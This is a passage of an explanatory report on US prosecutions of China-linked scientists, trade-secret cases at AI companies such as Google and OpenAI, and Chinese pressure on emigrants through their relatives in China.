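Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, was the best-known scientist the initiative prosecuted, and he has no Chinese ancestry. His research group received more than $15 million in federal grants between 2008 and 2019. Without telling Harvard, he became a "strategic scientist" at Wuhan University of Technology and then signed a three-year Thousand Talents contract.

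The contract provided Lieber a salary of up to $50,000 a month, up to $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan, according to the Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses*. In return, Lieber agreed to work for the Wuhan university for at least nine months a year, train its young researchers, apply for patents and publish under its name, Chemistry World reported. That time commitment is hard to reconcile with a full-time chair at Harvard.

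Prosecutors charged Lieber with lying about the contract to federal authorities in 2018 and 2019, when the Defense Department and NIH were asking questions, and with hiding the income. Signing the contract was legal, and he was not charged with giving the Wuhan university anything secret. The university had paid part of his salary into a Chinese bank account that he opened with its officials in 2012. Prosecutors said he received some of the rest as $100 bills in brown paper packaging, according to WHDH's *Ex-Harvard prof sentenced, fined for lying about China ties*.

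In December 2021 a jury convicted Lieber on all six counts: two of making false statements, two of filing false tax returns and two of failing to report the bank account. Prosecutors asked for three months in prison, but in April 2023 the judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail and two years of supervised release, with the first six months in home confinement. Voice of America reported a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution for unpaid tax. The penalty was close to that for an ordinary tax case, despite the size of his contract.

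Lieber's prosecution in the United States ended his career at Harvard, and in April 2025 he openly took a full-time professorship at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

### Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, also worked part time at Beijing University of Technology. He had NASA funding, and NASA is the only major science agency that bars grantees from collaborating with China or a Chinese-owned company on a funded project. In February 2020 prosecutors charged Hu with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. They alleged that he hid the Beijing post from his university, which then falsely assured NASA that it was complying with the rule.

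The FBI first suspected Hu of spying, but agents watched him for nearly two years without finding evidence of espionage. The case that went to trial in June 2021 concerned what he had disclosed on forms. The defense pointed to documents in which Hu had mentioned the Beijing university, and to his US university's confusing guidance about whether NASA's rule covered its professors. The jury could not agree on a verdict.

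The judge acquitted Hu on every count that September rather than allow a second trial. The judge reasoned that the prosecution had not shown that Hu meant to defraud NASA, even if a jury believed he had concealed the Beijing affiliation from the university. The evidence did not establish that Hu understood NASA's rule to apply to his work, and NASA received the research it had paid for.

Gorski and Toomey (2021), civil liberties lawyers writing for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, cite the prosecutions of Hu and Franklin Tao as examples of the government treating employment or administrative matters as crimes. The description seems fair in Hu's case, because an incomplete form is very different from fraud, though a university might well discipline a professor for it.

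### Gang Chen

Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021 with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement, but the case never went to trial. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, summarizes the central allegation as a failure to disclose enough about his ties to China in grant applications. The applications were to the Energy Department, and the ties were mostly advisory roles, such as reviewing proposals for a Chinese science foundation.

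Prosecutors announcing the case also mentioned about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that the money was for a collaboration with MIT as an institution and had not gone to Chen personally. This undercut the impression that Chen had been on a Chinese payroll.

On January 20, 2022, the court dismissed all charges at the prosecutors' request. According to the law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*, the prosecutors had concluded that they could no longer meet their burden of proof. The reason given in press reports was that Energy Department officials had told them that the application form did not require Chen to list the roles, and that knowing about the roles would not have changed the decision to fund the research. If so, investigators could have learned this before the arrest by asking the Energy Department.

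### Franklin Tao

The case of Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, is the most useful for understanding the law because an appeals court examined it in detail. Moritz (2024) wrote the 2–1 majority opinion in *United States of America v. Feng Tao*.

The case began when a visiting scholar, angry with Tao about credit for a paper, tried to extort $300,000 from him by threatening to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". Tao ignored the demand. The scholar then sent the FBI an anonymous accusation, and later impersonated other people to make more. The FBI found no evidence of espionage, but it discovered that Tao might have accepted a second full-time job in China.

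The evidence that Tao concealed his dealings with Fuzhou University was fairly strong. He applied to the Changjiang Scholars Program in July 2017 and was accepted. Fuzhou University then sent him a draft contract for five years of full-time work. He asked a colleague at another university whether he could go part time at Kansas, and acknowledged that saying nothing would be "problematic" if anyone looked into it. He asked a Kansas colleague for similar advice but said the offer came from Germany. In 2018 he recruited students for a laboratory in Fuzhou, arranged a semester free of teaching, and left the disclosure section of his annual university form blank. That December he flew to China, where he spent most of his time until the FBI arrested him in August 2019. However, prosecutors had no direct evidence that he and Fuzhou University finalized a contract.

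Prosecutors charged Tao with seven counts of wire fraud and three of false statements, and dropped two of the ten before trial. In 2022 a jury convicted him on four counts and acquitted him on the other four. The trial judge threw out the three fraud convictions because the prosecution had not proved a scheme to take money or property from the university or the agencies. Tao was sentenced to time already served on the remaining conviction, a false-statement count for the blank form.

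The appeals court overturned that conviction too, in July 2024. It assumed without deciding that the form was false, and considered only whether the falsehood was material. The court held that the prosecution must identify an actual decision that the statement could have influenced. It found none, because Kansas had submitted Tao's last applications to the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation in 2017, and both agencies had awarded the money before he filled in the form in September 2018. The university made no further applications for him.

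The prosecution also argued that the form prevented the university from managing conflicts of interest on the National Science Foundation's behalf. Moritz rejected this too, because the foundation's conflict policy covered only certain financial interests above $10,000, and the prosecution had not shown that Tao had one. The Energy Department had no such policy. The prosecution pointed out that both agencies had suspended Tao's grants, but they did so after his indictment, and Moritz wrote that the government "may not manufacture materiality by charging someone with a federal crime".

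Judge Briscoe dissented and would have upheld the conviction, because she thought the majority gave the timing too much weight. Both agencies were still paying for Tao's research when he submitted the form, and both would have wanted to know about a full-time commitment elsewhere. Earlier rulings had also held that a lie could be material even if the official had already decided.

Briscoe's view of what the agencies cared about is sensible, but without the majority's rule, almost any inaccurate form at a university with federal grants could become a federal crime. The majority still stated plainly that Tao had concealed the relationship from his employer. The result might have been different if Kansas had submitted another grant application based on the blank form. Lieber, by contrast, had lied directly to federal agencies that were deciding what to do about him.

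According to Freedom House, Tao borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars from relatives in China and members of his church to pay for lawyers.

### The China Initiative in numbers

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so outsiders had to work out the totals. Guo, Aloe and Hao made the most complete count in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, published by MIT Technology Review in December 2021. Using the department's web page, court records and interviews, they identified 77 cases with 148 individual defendants.

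Only 19 of the 77 cases, about a quarter, included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers trade secret theft and economic espionage. Another 23 concerned what the journalists called research integrity, mostly failures to disclose Chinese ties. The rest included hacking, illegal exports and visa fraud. As the initiative moved toward academics, research integrity cases rose from none in its first year to about half of the new cases in 2020.

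About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. The rate was low partly because many cases were still open, and some defendants were in China and unlikely ever to appear in an American court. The outcomes for scientists are more informative. A tally by the legal news service Law360, reproduced in APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, listed 24 cases against academics and government scientists, of which nine had already ended in acquittal or dismissal. That is a high proportion, since federal prosecutors ordinarily lose very few of the cases they bring.

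APA Justice, which campaigns for Asian American scientists, published the tally because the Justice Department had just removed failed cases, including Hu's, from its web page. The removals made prosecutors' success rate on the page look higher than it was.

MIT Technology Review found that 130 of the 148 defendants, or 88 percent, were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone does not prove bias, because the initiative was about China, many defendants were Chinese citizens living in China, and Beijing's recruiters concentrate on the diaspora. A fair test would compare how prosecutors treated people of different ancestry who had done the same thing, but nobody has published the data needed for one. The failed cases are a more direct reason for concern. In the cases of Hu and Tao, agents looked for a spy, found none and then charged the scientist over paperwork. It is reasonable to ask whether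 they would have kept looking if the professor had been working a second job in Germany.

### Why the Justice Department ended it

Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the end of the China Initiative in February 2022, a month after prosecutors dropped the case against Chen. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), Olsen said that Russia, Iran and North Korea were also threats, and that the department needed a broader approach than a program about one country. He also said the initiative had damaged trust. By grouping cases under that name, he said, the department had helped create a "harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to conduct involving China, or viewed people with ties to China differently.

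Olsen conceded that the perception existed but maintained that genuine national security concerns had driven the department's actions. He promised to be "relentless" against the Chinese government, which he said posed a threat unlike any other.

The changes for academics went beyond the name. Olsen's division would supervise these cases and weigh the evidence of intent, materiality and a connection to national or economic security before deciding whether to prosecute. The prosecutions of Hu, Chen and Tao had failed on intent and materiality. Where the evidence was weak, the division would consider civil or administrative penalties. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an earlier omission would be less likely to face charges. But a later administration could drop these policies without asking Congress.

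### "China Initiative 2.0"

Some lawyers believe this has now happened. In *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, Seth (2026) reported on a June 2026 panel where Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Chen, described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of scientists with links to China. Some of Fisher's clients had had their homes searched, and border officers had stopped others. Most had not been charged.

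The Trump administration has not revived the program under its old name. House members tried to do so through a spending bill for 2026, but lawmakers removed the provision after 82 civil rights organizations objected, according to *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026). Clay Zhu, a California lawyer on the same panel, said authorities now preferred civil enforcement to prosecution because it attracts less attention and works better. Both lawyers represent people under investigation and are likely to notice an increase early, but neither gave a count. Civil inquiries also leave few public records, so it is hard to tell whether the total is higher than in 2019.

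The criminal cases that have become public differ from those of the original initiative in that several concern biological samples rather than grant forms. In November 2025, border officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport detained Youhuang Xiang, a biology researcher at Indiana University. Investigators accused him of smuggling *E. coli* material from China and concealing his Communist Party membership. Xiang spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty to smuggling in April 2026, and returned to China under a deportation order. Yunqing Jian, a plant scientist at the University of Michigan, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling material related to a crop fungus and lying to investigators. The judge sentenced her to the five months she had already served.

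Both scientists admitted a crime, unlike Hu, Chen and Tao. The government defends such cases by arguing that undeclared biological material can endanger farming or public health whatever the carrier intends, and that smugglers evade the inspections meant to catch it. When prosecutors charged Jian, the US attorney in Detroit called the alleged conduct a matter of the gravest national security concern, but at her sentencing the prosecution acknowledged that it had no evidence of a malicious purpose. The guilty pleas support the claim that these researchers broke import rules, but not officials' more alarming language when they announced the charges. Neither case involved a talent contract or the theft of research.

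Democrats on the House committee that deals with China raised a different objection at a hearing in June 2026. Representative Greg Stanton of Arizona complained that the administration had closed federal offices that tracked foreign influence even as it pursued individual researchers.

The investigation closest to AI involved XiaoFeng Wang, a computer scientist at Indiana University who specializes in security and privacy. On March 28, 2025, federal agents searched two homes belonging to Wang and his wife, Nianli Ma, who had worked in the university's library. The university dismissed Wang the same day and removed his profile from its website. Colleagues told the press that the university had earlier asked him about a Chinese research grant from 2017 and 2018 that appeared to name him. The couple's lawyer said that spring that neither had been arrested and that no charges were pending. The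 searches required a judge to find probable cause, but neither the FBI nor the university publicly explained what Wang was suspected of. Nothing in the public record establishes that he concealed the grant or passed any research to China.

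## What has been proved about employees of AI companies?

The case against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, was much stronger than the failed prosecutions of Hu, Chen and Tao, because the FBI found copies of Google's confidential files in his personal accounts. In January 2026 a jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets and had intended or known that this would benefit the Chinese government. The judge later upheld the finding of theft but overturned the finding about benefiting the Chinese government.

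### What Ding took

Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23, and worked for two chip design companies before Google hired him in 2019. He wrote software for the data centers where Google links thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. The job gave him authorized access to confidential documents on how these systems worked.

The Wire China reported in its account of the trial that Ding began corresponding with a recruiter in China in August 2020. By early 2022 the recruiter had put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. In May 2022 Ding spoke with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup, and on May 21 he uploaded 129 files to a personal account. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month.

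According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied material from Google's internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded the PDFs. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details, such as authors' names and folder locations, that the company's monitoring software used to flag confidential files.

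By the spring of 2023 Ding had uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The charges concerned 105 of the documents, which described the AI chips Google designs, the systems it builds around another supplier's chips, the software that runs both, and a custom network card. The seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment did not include model weights.

Ding spent five months in China from October 2022, raising money for Rongshu. He resigned from the company in April 2023 and started his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for AI supercomputers. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, which later took a 7 percent stake. Prosecutors said he had invented a reference from a Google vice president, using an email account he had set up in that person's name.

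He did not tell Google about either company. That November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A few days later he circulated a company document containing this line about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

### How Google caught him

On December 2, 2023, while Ding was in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed these uploads but missed the others. A Google investigator questioned him by video six days later. Ding said he had wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

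The investigator did not know that Ding was in China. Ding had given his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office for him. Google had an alert for employees whose badge and internet address were in different places, but the company failed to spot the mismatch.

In late December someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing presentation. Google does not appear to have known until then that Ding had his own company. He had just resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7. Google's security team searched his network history, found the earlier uploads and called the FBI, whose agents searched his home on January 6, 2024.

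Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats had been "horrific". The scale of the monitoring partly excuses this, since the software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day.

### Theft and economic espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets. Both charges required proof that he had stolen the secrets.

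| | Trade secret theft | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands to gain | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic or reputational |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Jury, January 2026 | Guilty on seven counts | Guilty on seven counts |
| Judge, June and August 2026 | Upheld | Acquitted |

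Ding's lawyers tried to get the espionage counts dismissed in 2025, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law required neither sponsorship nor disclosure, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that Beijing had asked for, paid for or received the files. They did have to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, not just himself or "China as a country".

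Chhabria let the charges go to trial but already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help the government. At a hearing that April, he said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

At trial, the prosecution relied on Ding's dealings in late 2023. He had quoted Chinese government AI policies in a presentation for investors, and a company memo listed government agencies and public universities as intended customers. He had also met a representative of a state-owned company in Shanghai and later reported that it would co-invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan.

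### The talent plan application

Around early December 2023, Ding applied to a talent recruitment program overseen by Shanghai's Xuhui district. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes his application, in which he wrote that he would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The jury also heard evidence about why the Chinese government sets up such programs.

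The application was useful to prosecutors because in it Ding told a government body how his work would help China. But anyone asking a district government for support has an obvious reason to say this. The indictment does not allege that the program accepted or paid him.

Ding applied to a talent program about seven months after the last upload that prosecutors charged as theft, so the application cannot have prompted the uploads. US officials often warn that such programs encourage people to steal, and Ding may have known about them earlier, but the job offer from Rongshu is a more likely incentive.

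The espionage counts failed because of the same gap in time. The charged thefts ended in April 2023, but the evidence of Ding's dealings with state bodies began that September. Chhabria told prosecutors in June 2026 that it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in the autumn, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could find he had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022.

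Prosecutors also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was already seeking state customers. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reported that, at an earlier hearing, Judge Chhabria doubted this was a new theft because Ding had only moved "the stuff he already stole to a different medium". The judge also thought prosecutors had not told the jury that the download was a theft.

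On August 20, 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's reasoning that the trial produced no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. Even in late 2023, Chhabria wrote, the evidence merely suggested an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

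A clearer argument about the December download might have helped prosecutors, but that last finding suggests they would still have struggled. The ruling overturned the jury's verdict, which the FBI had called the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

### Motive and the question of coercion

Almost everything known about Ding's motive points to ambition. A prosecutor told the jury that Ding stole and lied "to make himself rich", to make his company successful, and to help government-controlled organizations. Ding told FBI agents that he took the notes "only for my career", but the jury never heard this because the agents had not read him his rights.

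The defense argued that the files were personal notes to help the engineer remember his work. Prosecutors had no evidence that he forwarded the files to anyone, or even opened them after the upload. But they argued that he uploaded more documents when investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. If so, he was probably using the files to prepare his answers, which would be theft for a commercial purpose.

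One exchange from the summer when Ding was copying Google's internal documents suggests that he understood where the legal line was. When Rongshu's chairman asked him to brief colleagues on Google's internal library, Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not confidential after a person left the job. US law draws roughly the same distinction between trade secrets and general experience.

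On the available evidence, Ding was not coerced. Neither the indictment nor The Wire China's account of the trial mentions any threat to him, any approach by a security officer, or any pressure through relatives. He was looking for jobs in China almost two years before the first upload. If he had acted under threat, he would have had a strong reason to tell the court, though he might have kept quiet if his family was in danger.

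### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

On September 1, 2026, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, and cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product.

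The lack of an espionage conviction does not fully explain the short sentence. Chenguang Gong, a southern California engineer who took files on missile-launch detection technology, received a 46-month sentence after pleading guilty to one count of trade secret theft, according to the Department of Justice.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the State Department imposed sanctions on October 19, while Ding was appealing his conviction. The sanctions cover his company, as well as the incubator MiraclePlus and three entities connected to it. The law behind the sanctions applies to foreign parties that engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. But sanctions are an executive branch decision, not a court finding, and at Ding's trial prosecutors had presented MiraclePlus as one of the parties he deceived.

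Some press coverage does not yet reflect the acquittal. In November 2026, *China's spy network in the Golden State* (Winton and Jarvie, 2026) still included a Google software engineer in a list of roles that Chinese spies had assumed, with a link to the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

The other prominent criminal case at a frontier lab involves Saudi Arabia, and no court has yet decided the central facts. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The FBI's complaint alleges that on September 30, 2026, staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the allegations, including that cameras had shown Alfozan near the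 room, which he was not authorized to enter, and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and ID.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty. They have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

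The claims about the Saudi state come from arguments over bail. Prosecutors say a member of the royal family exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with Alfozan in 2025 and 2026, trying to recruit him for a planned AI project in his home country. They also say the Saudi consulate offered to help with his bail, and that the government bought his wife and infant son a ticket home after his arrest (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026).

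Prosecutors used these claims to argue that Alfozan might flee. Whether he was recording for someone, and for whom, is a separate question. A government can lawfully try to hire a citizen back from abroad, and it may help the family of a citizen under arrest without having employed that citizen as a spy. Alfozan's lawyer says prosecutors have acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors say they are still investigating and do not yet know what he intended to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer. The court released him on a $1 million bond in late November, and prosecutors have asked it to revoke the release.

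### Saudi recruitment at Twitter

An earlier case at Twitter, another San Francisco company, is an example of a proven link to a state. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, gave a high-level Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents who posted on the platform. The official wired him $300,000.

In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of six offenses, including acting as a foreign agent without notifying the US government, and acquitted him of five others. In June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed one of the six convictions (*Abouammo v. United States*, 2026). Abouammo had created a fake invoice at his home in Seattle to mislead the FBI, and the justices held unanimously that prosecutors should have tried him for it there, not in San Francisco. The ruling did not concern the foreign-agent conviction.

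According to CBS News, a 2019 FBI complaint accused Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter, of using his position to access confidential user data, but the allegation remains unproved.

In Abouammo's case, prosecutors could name the Saudi official, trace the money and identify what the official received. They had no comparable evidence against Ding and have not produced any against Alfozan. But Twitter was a social media company, and the official wanted information about critics, not technology. The case proves that a foreign government has paid an employee of an American technology company for the company's confidential information, but it does not prove that this has happened at a frontier lab.

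### The New York Times investigation

On December 2, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that foreign spies were targeting American AI companies more often and more aggressively. It drew on court records and over 20 interviews with security experts, people working at the companies and former law enforcement officials. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of the report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes threats from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. The court cases it mentions are those of Ding and Alfozan, so they add no proven state link.

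The newer claims come mostly from people the *Times* did not name. An engineer in Google's AI division said a woman approached him at a New York gym, claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her and later heard she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account, which makes the meeting more credible. But IANS's report of the account does not identify a government behind her or any secret she obtained.

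A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected "honey traps", attempts to get secrets through romance or sex, had nearly doubled in a year. The estimate had no starting number, so it could mean a handful of cases or hundreds. Reports may also have risen because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised staff in 2026 on precautions such as avoiding strangers at industry events.

The *Times* report appeared during a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at the company Megaspeed. US officials believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset. Three House committee chairmen called her a "publicly reported" one, but they relied on press reports and added no evidence. China's foreign ministry says the allegation is unsubstantiated, and Jensen Huang told House leaders in writing that he did not believe she was a spy.

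The *Times* also cited six people who said the Trump administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort of the Justice and Commerce departments against technology theft. The strike force had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. A White House official replied that the administration had taken other enforcement and counterintelligence measures. If prosecutions decline, courts will test fewer of these suspicions.

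## How does a state put pressure on people abroad through their relatives?

Governments can put pressure on people abroad by threatening the relatives they left behind. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* calls this "coercion by proxy". It is one form of transnational repression, a general term for governments' efforts to silence, threaten or harm people beyond their borders. Governments can also pay for what they want, as when a Saudi official paid a Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, for confidential information.

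Most of the detailed evidence is about China. Five people wanted there for corruption, four living in the United States and one in Canada, told Human Rights Watch (2018) what had happened to their families. All five said they were the subject of an Interpol red notice, which asks police worldwide to help find a wanted person. The sample is small, and people accused of corruption have a reason to present themselves as victims, but dozens of Chinese government and media reports on returned fugitives generally supported their accounts. In 2025, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) documented similar methods against critics of the government.

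### How the pressure reaches the target

Police start by identifying the relatives. Kang (2025), an Associated Press reporter, described a leaked copy of software from Landasoft, a Chinese company that sold such tools to the Communist Party's disciplinary investigators. The software had a button for "associated persons management" and extra features for holidays such as Valentine's Day, when couples and families tend to phone each other. Police could probably find most emigrants' parents without special software. A captain in Shanghai's economic crime police told state media that "a fugitive is like a kite", because the string is still in China.

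Officers then visit the relatives or summon them. One businessman told Human Rights Watch that for over a year, police came to his family's home for an hour or two at a time, about twice a week at first and later two or three times a month. Another man said officials had summoned his sister one day, his brother the next and his niece the day after. The officers usually showed no legal documents.

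Some officers are polite when they put pressure on relatives. Jiang Shengda, a Chinese artist and activist in Paris, told ICIJ that plainclothes police had been meeting his parents in teahouses and private dining rooms for months. His parents didn't tell him until a few days before China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Paris in May 2024. During the visit, officers warned his father that if Jiang embarrassed Xi, "it'd be difficult for us to handle". Jiang spoke at a demonstration anyway.

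Relatives usually deliver the message, as Chinese police have planned. Training slides from 2013, leaked from a county police bureau in Xinjiang, list 18 methods for controlling people officials consider a threat, including the "emotional influence of kinship". According to the slides, parents and children can influence each other, and wives can discourage husbands from taking risks. A frightened mother may sincerely want her son to stop, and he may find her much harder to refuse than a police officer.

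If the target does not give in, the state may punish the relatives. One target's brother lost his job at a state-owned company and had to spend every day in the prosecutors' office without pay. Officials told him he would get his wages when his brother came home. Other relatives, one of them eight years old, learned only at the border that they were banned from leaving the country. Authorities also froze bank accounts, including one that held a daughter's school fees. In the most serious case, prosecutors detained the sister and adult son of Xie Weidong, a former Supreme People's Court judge living in Canada. They released the sister after about four months, but the son was still in detention more than a year after his arrest.

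Officials can reverse most of these penalties by restoring a salary, unfreezing an account or releasing a prisoner, so the target still has a reason to comply after the punishment has begun.

### What officials ask for

In all five Human Rights Watch cases, officials wanted the target to return to China. Bringing people back is the declared aim of Fox Hunt and Sky Net, campaigns the government launched in 2014 and 2015 against people it accuses of corruption and other crimes. By December 2017, according to official figures, 51 of the 100 people on a most-wanted list had returned. Foreign governments had sent back ten of them, and 35 had come "voluntarily" after officials "persuaded" them. Chinese reports often attribute such returns to "family influence", but there is no count of how many involved threats. Kang, citing state media, puts the total brought back by all methods at more than 14,000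 people from over 120 countries.

Officials mostly want critics to keep quiet. In 2020 Zhihao Kong, a graduate student at Purdue University in Indiana, published an open letter praising the students killed at Tiananmen Square in 1989. His parents called in tears to say that officers from the Ministry of State Security (MSS) had told them to make him stop "or we are all in trouble". After another call, he withdrew from an online event he had agreed to speak at. Some members of Jiang's group in Paris also gave up their activism after police approached their families.

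Less often, officials want information. In 2021 French police arrested a Chinese-born citizen of Singapore, whom ICIJ calls H., on a red notice that accused him of money laundering. Chinese officials telephoned him and offered to cancel the notice and unblock his accounts if he returned and helped them prosecute a former vice minister of public security. They also had Jack Ma, the cofounder of Alibaba, call to persuade him. H. told Ma that the authorities had arrested his elder sister to threaten him, and in another recorded call he asked an official to release her. A friend of his, a Hong Kong official, said that the authorities always used "the same two tricks", freezing money and threatening the family. H. stayed in France, where a court refused to extradite him.

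### The Fox Hunt trial in Brooklyn

The first American trial over Fox Hunt produced some of the strongest evidence of pressure through relatives, because prosecutors had to prove their case to a jury. The target of the pressure was a former Chinese official living in New Jersey, identified in court papers as John Doe #1. China had sought his return since 2012 and had obtained red notices against him and his wife.

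In April 2017 a police officer and a prosecutor from Wuhan brought the man's 82-year-old father to a relative's house in New Jersey to persuade the man to return to China. The father had recently had a brain hemorrhage and was so frail that a doctor traveled with him. Chinese officials also threatened to jail the man's sister, who was still in China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Three Defendants of Interstate Stalking of Chinese Nationals* (2023) places that threat during the father's visit, while the department's *Private Investigator Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* (2025) describes it as the way officials made the father travel. Officials may have used the threat both to make the father travel and to pressure the man to return.

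The visit also gave the officials the target's address, which they had lacked. Zhu Yong, who worked with them, had hired Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant, as a private investigator. McMahon followed the family from the relative's house and passed on the address. In September 2018, another member of the group, Zheng Congying, and an accomplice pounded on the target's door and left a note promising that if he returned and served ten years in prison, his wife and children "will be all right".

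The target stayed in the United States. In June 2023 a jury convicted McMahon, Zhu and Zheng of stalking, and McMahon and Zhu also of acting as illegal agents of China. Zhu received 24 months in prison, McMahon 18 and Zheng 16. The Wuhan police officer and prosecutor who directed the operation are among five defendants still at large.

President Donald Trump pardoned McMahon in November 2025. Associated Press' *Trump pardons ex-NYPD officer who was convicted of helping China* reported McMahon's claim that he thought he was working for a Chinese construction company. Prosecutors had presented evidence against this, including McMahon's statement after his arrest that his employers wanted the man back in China "so they could prosecute him". According to KRDO, a White House official claimed that key witnesses had fabricated incidents. If true, this would damage the whole case more than McMahon's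 claim would, but Zhu and Zheng were still serving their sentences when Trump issued the pardon.

### Li Chuanliang

When a target has many connections in China, officials can detain dozens of people, as they did in the case of Li Chuanliang. Li, a former vice mayor of Jixi in the northeast, was recovering from cancer in South Korea in 2020 when a friend warned him not to go home. He flew to the United States and applied for asylum. Chinese authorities detained more than 40 of his friends, relatives and associates, including his pregnant daughter. They found some of them by using facial recognition to track down their taxi drivers. Three of his former associates died in detention.

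Li had accused his former boss of corruption, and in August 2020 he told a dissident newspaper that he had quit the Communist Party. Chinese authorities accuse Li of corruption worth 3.1 billion yuan, about $435 million. He denies taking bribes or embezzling money, though he and his lawyers do not dispute that he had conflicts of interest. Kang reviewed thousands of pages of records and interviewed nine lawyers. The records and interviews support key parts of Li's account and show that confessions were coerced and legal records altered.

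The authorities opened their investigation in July 2020, a month before the interview, so the interview cannot have prompted it. But official statements and four people familiar with the case indicate that the central government became directly involved after Li spoke out, and that the pressure then increased. It is hard to tell how much of the treatment of his family was meant to bring him back. Prosecutors have charged some of his relatives and associates with crimes connected to his, and investigators may have detained others to get evidence against him. A corrupt official's family may have helped to hide money, but that would not explain why the authorities dug up the Li family grave.

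### The Georgia student

The best-documented case of a Chinese officer using this kind of leverage to recruit an informant in the United States is that of Sulaiman Gu, a chemistry student at the University of Georgia. Gu was already an outspoken activist. A police officer in Anhui province had harassed one of Gu's friends for years, even after the friend moved to Australia. In January 2018, the friend introduced Gu to the officer by phone, and the two friends pretended to be frightened dissidents who wanted to go home. They hoped to learn whether the police kept a blacklist of students abroad.

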